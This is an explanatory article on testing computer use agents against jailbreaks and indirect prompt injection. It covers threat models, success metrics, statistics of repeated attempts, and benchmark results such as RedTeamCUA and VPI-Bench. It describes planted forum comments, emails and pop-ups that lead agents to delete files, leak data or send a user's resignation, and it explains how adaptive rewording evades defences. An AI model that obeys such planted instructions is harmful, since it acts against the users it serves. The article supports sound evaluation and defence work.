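# Adaptive jailbreak and prompt injection attacks as a stress test for computer use agent safety

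## Computer use agents and the two ways of attacking them

A computer use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. It can therefore use almost any program without a special connection to it, and it can do most of the damage that a person at the keyboard could. Developers and academic researchers attack agents to learn how often someone could make them cause harm. Most such tests run a prepared list of attacks and count the successes. A real attacker can look at what failed and try something else, and tests that allow for this often produce very different results for the same agent.

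### The agent loop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), which introduces a test environment that many later safety tests build on, describes the agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step t, the computer is in a state s_t that the agent can only partly observe. The agent gets an observation o_t, which consists of the user's instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a structured text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, which operating systems maintain mainly for screen readers. The model reasons about the observation and picks an action a_t, such as clicking a certain pixel or typing a string. The action moves the computer to a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent gets a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which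 was 15 in the paper's experiments.

Commercial agents run on the same cycle. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, Claude only requests actions, and the developer's own software performs them and returns the results. This repeats without user input until Claude stops requesting actions. Claude can request several actions in a single turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one turn can complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the turn.

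In a simple chatbot, most of the text comes from the user and the worst outcome is a bad answer. An agent reads new material at every turn of the loop, much of it written by strangers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), on OpenAI's browser agent, lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary webpages among the places where hostile instructions may appear. A misled agent could forward a private email, send money or delete files. Language models in general have this weakness because, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains, they receive data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who controls some of the data can try to disguise an instruction as data.

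Prompt injection is harder to prevent when an agent works through a screen. Many other agents call software functions with clearly separated inputs, and a security layer can mark each input as trusted or untrusted. As Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, a screenshot lacks this separation because the application's own toolbar and a stranger's comment are pixels in one image. A filter also can't judge a click from the action alone, since its effect depends on what is under the cursor. The accessibility tree might help to separate trusted from untrusted content, but a webpage's code can remove elements from the tree or move them to another branch, and some regions visible on the screen never appear in it. Anthropic warns customers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in webpages or images, even when they conflict with the customer's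 instructions.

### Two attackers and one harmless task

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the user is often the victim.

Writers use the two terms inconsistently, so older texts can confuse a newcomer. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for treating jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" by the primary user. The techniques do overlap, and NIST notes that planted text may borrow from jailbreaks. But the two attacks call for opposite behaviour, because the agent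 has to refuse its user in a jailbreak but keep serving its user and disregard someone else in an injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a free photo-sorting program by following the directions in a forum thread. The agent takes a screenshot, opens the browser and finds the thread. It scrolls through the first post and the replies, opens a terminal, types the installation command and checks that the program starts.

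An injection would enter when the agent reads the replies, since anyone with a forum account can post one. If the agent mistakes an attacker's harmful instruction for part of the installation, it will carry it out a few turns later in the terminal, with the user's own permissions. The user made an innocent request and may see only a working program. Because the user has told the agent to follow directions from the page, a blanket rule against obeying web content would block the installation too. The agent has to work out which directions belong to the job. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) builds its test environment around tasks like this, in which a user looks something up online and has the agent act on it locally.

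In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, a user might ask the same agent to install covert monitoring software on a partner's laptop, a request its developer has trained it to decline. The attack can be in the user's first instruction or in the messages that follow a refusal. The user can learn from each reply and rephrase the request at once, whereas someone who plants a prompt injection in a forum comment may never find out which agents read it or what they did.

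### What the attacker can do

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, sees, knows and wants. In NIST's vocabulary, a jailbreak requires "query access", the ability to send the model input, while an injection requires "resource control", the ability to alter something the model will read. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have everything including the model's weights, to black-box, where they know almost nothing about the system's internals. The attacker may want to block a service, corrupt what the system does, extract private information or enable misuse.

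Published threat models for computer use agents differ widely. Liao and colleagues let the attacker write only where a site lets ordinary users write, with no access to the user's instruction or to the agent's prompts and weights, and they criticise earlier work that gave the attacker control of the whole webpage. In *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the attacker also knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design, and plants visible text in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits the attacker to a bounded region such as a forum post, but lets the attacker see the screens, the actions, the reasoning that the model returns and the scorer's verdict, which is much more than a stranger on a forum would see. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that an attacker could learn from one accessible agent and then use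 the lessons against another. Seip and colleagues assume that the user has listed trusted websites and contacts in advance, and they exclude break-ins at those sources, so any safety they demonstrate holds only under those conditions.

The threat model also specifies whether the attacker may revise the attack. In a fixed attack, which many papers call "static", the tester writes the hostile text beforehand and does not change it in response to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on the defence or the target's responses, usually within an attempt budget, which limits the number of tries against one scenario. The feedback may be only a pass or fail, or it may be much more detailed. For example, OpenAI's in-house automated attacker can try a draft on a simulated copy of the target and read the full reasoning trace, which the company does not disclose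 to outside users.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran both kinds of test on seven agents, using the same 1,024 browser tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. With up to 64 attempts per task, starting from the original text and stopping at the first confirmed success, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95.41% for Kimi K2, the least resistant. The wording of the attack and the number of attempts both changed between the two measurements, so the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

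### What the tests count

The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the two can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 50% if the successes fall in 50 different scenarios, but 5% if they all fall in the same five.

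*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated attempts raise the measured success of jailbreaks on chat models. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, the number of responses per prompt in one published jailbreak study, that chance is 98%. That study compared its own method's success rate over 392 attempts with a rival method's rate over one attempt, and concluded that its own was more effective. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, by a slightly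 different judge. A fair control for an adaptive attack is therefore the same number of attempts without any revision between them.

Attack success rates from the agent benchmarks also can't be compared directly. Liao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both run each example three times, but the former count an attack as successful if any run succeeds, while the latter report the average. An agent that gives in on one run out of three in every scenario would have an attack success rate of 100% by the first method and 33% by the second.

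A low success rate can also mean that the agent lacked the skill to complete the attack, so both groups report an attempt rate, the share of cases in which the agent tries to carry out the attacker's goal. On an imitation of the BBC's news site, Cao and colleagues found that a browser agent running GPT-4o attempted the malicious task in 94.7% of cases and completed it in 49.1%. In nearly half of the cases, then, the agent tried and failed, and a more competent model would have caused harm. Some agents never reach the page with the injection. Liao and colleagues therefore run two versions of the test. One starts the agent directly at the planted text, which isolates its resistance to the injection, and the other starts at the beginning of the task, which is closer to real use.

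An agent that does nothing is safe from injections, so testers also measure how often an agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with separate checks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. To measure completion without an attack, the experimenters remove only the injection. With one model, they also added an instruction to act without asking for clarification, because an agent that stops to ask doesn't complete the task. Defenses can greatly reduce task completion. In one comparison by Seip and colleagues, their design completed 86.2% of tasks, while an earlier design that keeps the planning model from seeing the screen completed 18.5%.

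Joint success is the strictest measure from the attacker's side: the attacker's goal and the user's task must both be complete at the end of the same run. Applied to the photo program, the measures come apart like this:

| What the agent does | Attempt | Attack success | User's task completed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the program, ignores the planted text | no | no | yes | no |
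| Installs the program and carries out the planted instruction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carries out the planted instruction, never installs the program | yes | yes | no | no |
| Starts on the planted instruction, fails, installs the program | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stops and does nothing | no | no | no | no |

Xiong and colleagues use joint success as their main criterion because a user is less likely to notice an attack when the agent also completes the user's task. This criterion excludes some serious failures. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The agent never wrote the reply, so the attack would not count as a joint success. The choice of criterion made little difference in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because the agent also completed the user's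 task in 87.5% to 100% of the runs that met the attacker's goal, depending on the model.

### How testers decide that an attack succeeded

One way to tell whether an agent completed a task or an attack succeeded is to inspect the computer afterwards. Xie and colleagues wrote scripts that check the final state of the system, for instance whether a site's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a spreadsheet holds the right table. Liao and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues do the same for attacks, checking whether a file has disappeared or a permission has changed. These checks work regardless of the route the agent took, and the wording of an attack can't affect how they score the result. However, they miss attempts that fell short and any damage that the scripts' writers did not think to check for.

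The alternative is to have another language model judge a record of the run. The judge can recognise attempts and partly completed harm, such as when an agent uploads a private file but does not go on to delete it. Cao and colleagues take a majority vote of three judges. The vote agreed with human labels in 98% of cases on whether the agent attempted the malicious task and in 95% on whether it completed it. Liao and colleagues use a judge only for the attempt rate. They object to using one for success because the injection may mislead the judge too.

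Even an honest judge's mistakes distort the measured attack success rate. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The distortion is worst for the safest agents. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report about 6%. Adaptive tests that stop at the first apparent success are even more vulnerable to false positives. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of failed attempts and its errors were independent, it would report a success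 in 47% of scenarios where all 64 attempts had failed.

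## Why a fixed set of attacks can understate risk

Security engineers judge a protection against an opponent who has had time to learn how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything but the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning. The tester should assume that the attacker fully understands the defence, and the defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A safety prompt that works only while its wording stays hidden would fail this condition if a user could get the agent to repeat it.

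Security against an attacker is a much stricter standard than ordinary reliability. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. It would be very dependable for most purposes, and a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way through, so the defender has to show that there is none.

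### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers learned from image classifiers how much a fixed set of attacks can understate risk. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The usual method for finding one computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats.

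Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them, by design or by accident, made the gradient useless, so the standard attack failed even though adversarial images still existed. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training, and the better one still classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

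By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences and circumvented all of them with well-known tools. Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. An attack adapted to one defence becomes a fixed attack when it is run unchanged against another.

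Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Attackers of image classifiers could change each pixel only slightly, and they succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, and success means causing "harm", which takes judgment to recognise. Gradient methods also work poorly on text because words, unlike pixel values, can't change by tiny amounts. Researchers therefore lost the efficient automatic search that had exposed weaknesses in image defences.

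Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing practice became worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier, with researchers reusing old collections of jailbreaks and injections or running general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested failed badly. *PIArena* (2026), which introduces a platform for testing injections, criticises existing benchmarks for using only fixed templates that do not adapt to the defence.

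### Known attacks enter the training data

Developers train new models on attacks that worked against old ones. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes this as one of the main uses of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This use is sensible, but it makes the attacks a poor test of the new models. If a published attack succeeds less often against a newer model, the success rate alone can't show whether that model has become harder to manipulate in general or has only learned to recognise that attack.

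Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. Rando and colleagues note that companies update hosted models without announcing it, sometimes to patch newly published attacks. Companies also seldom disclose their training data, which may cover most of the internet, so a tester can't be sure that any public test set is new to the model.

In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and in 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Other researchers had reported 30.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how stale its templates are. These three numbers alone can't prove that, since the set-ups differed and the newer models may really be more robust. Damianakis and Psounis also quote a similar warning from Anthropic, in a system card (a document published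 with a new model), that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

Training a model to resist known attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey malicious instructions in text pasted by the user. A benchmark with attacks only in tool results would have shown the improvement but not the new vulnerability.

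### Defences overfit to a small test set

A defence can fit a test too closely even if no model was trained on the test items. Its designers try it on a benchmark, adjust it and try again until the attacks fail. If the benchmark has only a few attack templates, the resulting defence may work only against those templates.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, explain why fixed attacks can so easily understate the risk of prompt injection. Most of the defences they studied judge whether a piece of text resembles an injection, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and reword the text until it no longer resembles an injection. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of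 the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. However, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so the choice of cases probably accounts for some of the gap.

The survey *SoK* (2026) sorts injections into six classes by how the text is constructed, and finds that individual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them. Attackers facing a live defence relied heavily on techniques that are much rarer in curated collections. Obfuscation, which makes text hard for a filter to inspect, appeared in 69% of their injections, compared with 5% of the curated ones. Social engineering appeared in 67% of their injections and 29% of the curated ones.

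Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands the best available attack from class c. If the full set of classes is C and a benchmark covers only a subset S, then

min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c.

A benchmark with a fixed set of attack classes overstates an agent's robustness unless the set includes the class the agent is most vulnerable to. Adding more examples from the classes already in the set doesn't fix this.

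Adversarial training has the same weakness when its attacks are too similar. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers trained a model on additional machine-generated attacks, most of which followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### One try per scenario ignores repetition

Even a varied set of new attacks will understate risk if the tester tries each scenario once and the attacker can try many times. The size of the error depends on how the chance of success varies between scenarios.

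If every attempt in every scenario has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Suppose instead that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success in a fifth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but at least one of 50 attempts succeeds in only 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^50) of the scenarios, or 19.9%, and further attempts would barely raise that share.

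Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a third pattern for jailbreaks of chat models. They assume that the chance of success varies across harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a continuous distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Many requests are then very hard to get answered, but none is impossible. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests still unanswered shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The last column of the table applies their model with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, values chosen here to give the same 2% average.

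| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario yields at 2% | A fifth yield at 10%, the rest never | Chances vary smoothly, average 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% | 46% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% | 61% |

A test with one try per scenario can't distinguish these cases, because it would record about two successes in 100 scenarios in each of them. To tell them apart, the tester has to repeat attempts within the same scenario. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and used their model to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

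Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of the spread when they made the answers of Llama 2 chat models more random. At most settings, the average success rate per try stayed at around 20%, but the success rate within 49 tries rose. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

Someone who plants an injection may get repeated attempts without further work, since each new agent that reads the same forum comment is another try. Repetition alone can't get past the plateau in the third column, though. The attacker has to change the attack to succeed in the other four fifths of the scenarios, so an adaptive test needs to include revised attacks as well as more attempts.

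### What zero successes can establish

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate is p and the n attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 100 attempts the bound is 3.6%, and for 1,000 it is 0.37%. Some writers use a one-sided 95% bound instead, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and gives roughly 3/n, the "rule of three" of medical statistics. Kaur (2026) does this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and gets 0.57% for zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, while the two-sided formula gives 0.71%.

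A persistent attacker can therefore still have a good chance of success against an agent that resisted every attack in a test. A run of 100 failed attempts doesn't rule out a true success rate of 3.6% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 more independent attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test. Kaur argues that if an agent fails only on one family of attacks, and the test almost never draws from that family while real attackers use it constantly, the tester can see zero successes even though the true rate in deployment is close to 100%. No value of n fixes this, because a larger sample gives more information only about the tested distribution. To apply the bound to real use, the tester needs a separate reason to believe that the two distributions are alike, which is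 hard to believe when an attacker looks for untested methods.

The assumption that results are independent is often doubtful too. Benchmark authors write many variants of a few templates, and variants of the same template tend to fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The problem is greater in an adaptive campaign because each try depends on the ones before it. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

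Fixed tests can still rule out common failures on familiar inputs, and they are easy enough to repeat for every new version of an agent. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts in some category, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. At a rate of 0.1%, the same assurance takes 2,995 prompts, more than there are in any of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined.

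### Objections to adaptive tests

Adaptive tests may give the attacker feedback that no real attacker would have. Damianakis and Psounis accept this about their own tests, in which the attacker knows the user's task, reads a transcript of every failed attempt and never gets caught. They say that their numbers do not estimate risk in the wild. The usual justification for such tests is Kerckhoffs's argument that information leaks, and Xiong and colleagues argued that an attacker can practise on one agent before attacking another. This justifies generous assumptions about what the attacker knows, but it doesn't make the resulting success rate a forecast. A rate of 60% under generous feedback shows that the weakness exists and that a search can find it, but not how often real attackers will find it. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the defence's stated threat model, so breaking a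 defence with access that its threat model excludes doesn't refute the claims made for it.

Ordinary attackers may also be lazy, and most of them probably copy something that worked elsewhere. A defence that stops copied attacks therefore prevents real harm. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited. Rando and colleagues mention a related view, that a system of several imperfect protections may be secure enough in practice. But Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues would likewise give little credit to a defence that an attacker can break in a day on rented hardware. A fixed test with recent attacks suits an operator who wants to estimate next month's losses, for whom lazy attackers matter.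 It is a poor guide for an agent with access to a company's payments, where a single diligent attacker could do serious damage.

The result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the tester's skill. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had run adaptive tests in good faith and found nothing. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence. The claim about automation is weaker now that one language model can rewrite attacks against another, but people still had an advantage in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of scenarios. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the human participants together succeeded in 100%.

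An unskilled tester finds fewer successful attacks than an expert would, so a correctly scored adaptive test gives a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve under the same conditions. Comparisons between agents are less reliable. If the testers spent a month on one agent and an afternoon on another, the difference in success rates may reflect only the difference in effort.

Kaur shows that failing to break a system can, under the right conditions, be good evidence that it is safe. Nasr and colleagues agree with the complaint that such a failure proves little, and say that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁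 at 90% and q₀ at 10%, the odds fall to a ninth. A fixed benchmark used to detect a harm rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.05% in a safe system, would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptably safe systems, the odds fall by only a third. These numbers are illustrative, and q₀ in particular is hard to measure. To estimate q₁, the tester has to run the same procedure on a system already known to be vulnerable.

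### What an adaptive test has to report

"Adaptive" can mean anything from a few rewordings to months of expert work, so readers need to know the test conditions as well as the success rate. A test report should state what the attacker can write and where, and whether they can see the model's weights, its output probabilities or only its final output. For a computer use agent, it should also state which part of the screen the attacker controls. The report should also describe the feedback the attacker gets after each attempt, because a bare pass or fail helps them far less than a full transcript or a detector's confidence score.

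Testers should also say what the attacker knew about the defence and whether the defence was final when the attack began. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, so testers need a new attack if the defence later changes.

An attack budget should state the number of attempts per scenario and the compute used, since one attack program can use several times as much compute per attempt as another. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the attacker's budget and checking whether doubling the length of the search still raises it. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the final success rate mostly reflects when the testers stopped. Some developers already publish curves showing success by number of attempts.

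For scoring, the report should give the exact criterion for success, the error rate of any automated judge, the raw counts, and the agent's performance without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method. When testers run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a scenario as broken if any of the attacks broke it, rather than reporting only the attack with the best average. Raw counts are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

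Finally, the testers should run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the agent without the defence. If the attack succeeds in 80% of scenarios without the defence and 10% with it, the defence has greatly reduced that attacker's success. If it succeeds in 10% of scenarios either way, the low rate may only mean that the attack was weak, and the test provides no evidence that the defence helped.

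## What benchmarks with fixed attacks found

In early tests with fixed attacks, computer use agents fell for most of the attacks. By 2026, some newer agents resisted nearly all the attacks in such tests. Part of the improvement is probably real, but the tests differ in what the attacker knew, what the user had asked for and what counted as a success. Some agents also had low attack success rates because they weren't capable enough to carry out the harmful task.

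### Pop-ups, from 2024 to 2026

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) reports the best-known early figure. The testers drew clickable pop-ups on the screens of agents running five commercial models. On average, the agents clicked on a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The testers ignored these clicks and let the agent carry on with its task, so the figure measures how easily a pop-up distracted an agent, not how often an attacker could have done damage.

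The attacker in this study also wrote each pop-up using a summary of the user's request, which a real advertiser or hacker would rarely have. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell by 61%, to about a third of the steps. The default pop-ups also gave their exact position on the screen. Without that position, the click rate of a screenshot-only agent dropped from 93.3% to 11.3%, and Zhang, Yu and Yang think the agent had trouble working out where to click.

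Those five models are now outdated, and later tests suggest that newer commercial models handle pop-ups much better. As recently as 2025, the best of three web agents tested in *WAREX* still clicked on a malicious pop-up 87% of the time. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 mostly ignored pop-ups and banners, while the older GPT-4o clicked on every personalised pop-up under one of the two prompts tested. But GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice when a shop sent it to a different domain or changed a price, and went on to the checkout. *ANGLER* (2026) used an adaptive attacker and several kinds of planted content, including pop-ups. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 29% to 42% of the time, depending on the kind of content, but at most 0.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

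### VPI-Bench: attacks visible on the screen

Cao and colleagues built VPI-Bench to track attacks beyond the first click, through to the actual harm. It has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The planted text appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a chat message or an email on the other two. It is visible on the screen and present in the page's code, so it reaches agents that read either. In about 72% of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to do something on the local computer, such as delete a file. The rest stay within the browser.

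The two computer use agents ran on Anthropic's framework, and six others ran on Browser Use, an open-source framework that can control only a browser. The table shows how often they completed the malicious task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
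| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, browser only | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser only | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, browser only | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

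With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31.7% of the Amazon attacks succeeded on Anthropic's framework, and all of them succeeded on the other. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the protections built into Anthropic's framework. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two groups of agents faced different cases, and those for computer use agents often involved more work on the local machine. But difficulty can't fully explain the gap, since the computer use agent attempted only 47.8% of the Amazon attacks.

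Results also differed between pop-ups and messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the attack in about two thirds of the cases on Booking and the BBC, but neither Claude model did so in more than 16% of the email cases. An instruction to send something looks less strange in an inbox than in a pop-up on a news site. The user's request also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked just for a summary. The choice of user tasks can therefore change a benchmark's success rate a great deal, even if the agent stays the same.

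### RedTeamCUA: from a forum comment to the operating system

Liao and colleagues avoided pop-ups because most attackers can't add one to somebody else's website. Their RedTeamCUA sandbox connects OSWorld's virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of three web services: a forum modelled on Reddit, the chat program RocketChat and the file-sharing service ownCloud. The agent opens these copies in the desktop's browser, so text on a website can lead to damage on the computer, as it could in real life. The damage stays inside a virtual machine that the testers can reset. Scripts write each injection into a site's database or upload a file that contains it, and it appears to the agent as an ordinary comment, message or shared document.

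The benchmark built on this sandbox combines nine user tasks with 24 harmful goals, such as leaking a private file, deleting a system folder or stopping a service. Each combination has vague and detailed versions of the user's request, and plain-language and code versions of the injection, which makes 864 examples. All the injections follow one handwritten template and do not change when an attack fails, although other researchers have since rerun some of the cases with an adaptive attacker. The injection always matches the subject of the user's task. Liao and colleagues chose these high-risk conditions on purpose. Their success rates would therefore overstate how often an attacker who guessed the wrong subject would succeed.

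In the main test, the agent started on the page with the injection. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 66.2% of the examples, the computer use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9% and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6%. Much of Operator's advantage came from its safeguards, which ask the user to confirm important actions and warn of suspected injections. The testers assumed that the user would stop the attack when asked or warned. With a user who approved everything, Operator's rate was 30.9%.

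### How a clumsy agent can look safe

GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of the examples but completed it in far fewer. The gap was widest for data theft. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to leak the user's file in 88.3% of the relevant examples but never succeeded, so counting only completed attacks would make it look safe on those examples. Leaking a file takes several steps, while deleting one takes a single command, and the agents had only ten steps in this test.

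When an agent starts from the beginning of a task, an attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the injection, follows it and finishes what it asks for:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(follow | reach) × P(finish | follow).

Only the middle factor measures resistance to the injection. The other two measure skill, and they rise as models improve. Liao and colleagues ran 50 examples from start to finish, choosing those that had succeeded most often in the main test, and sorted the outcomes by hand. Their counts allow the three factors to be separated:

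| Agent | Reached the injection | Followed it, if reached | Finished, if followed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
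| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

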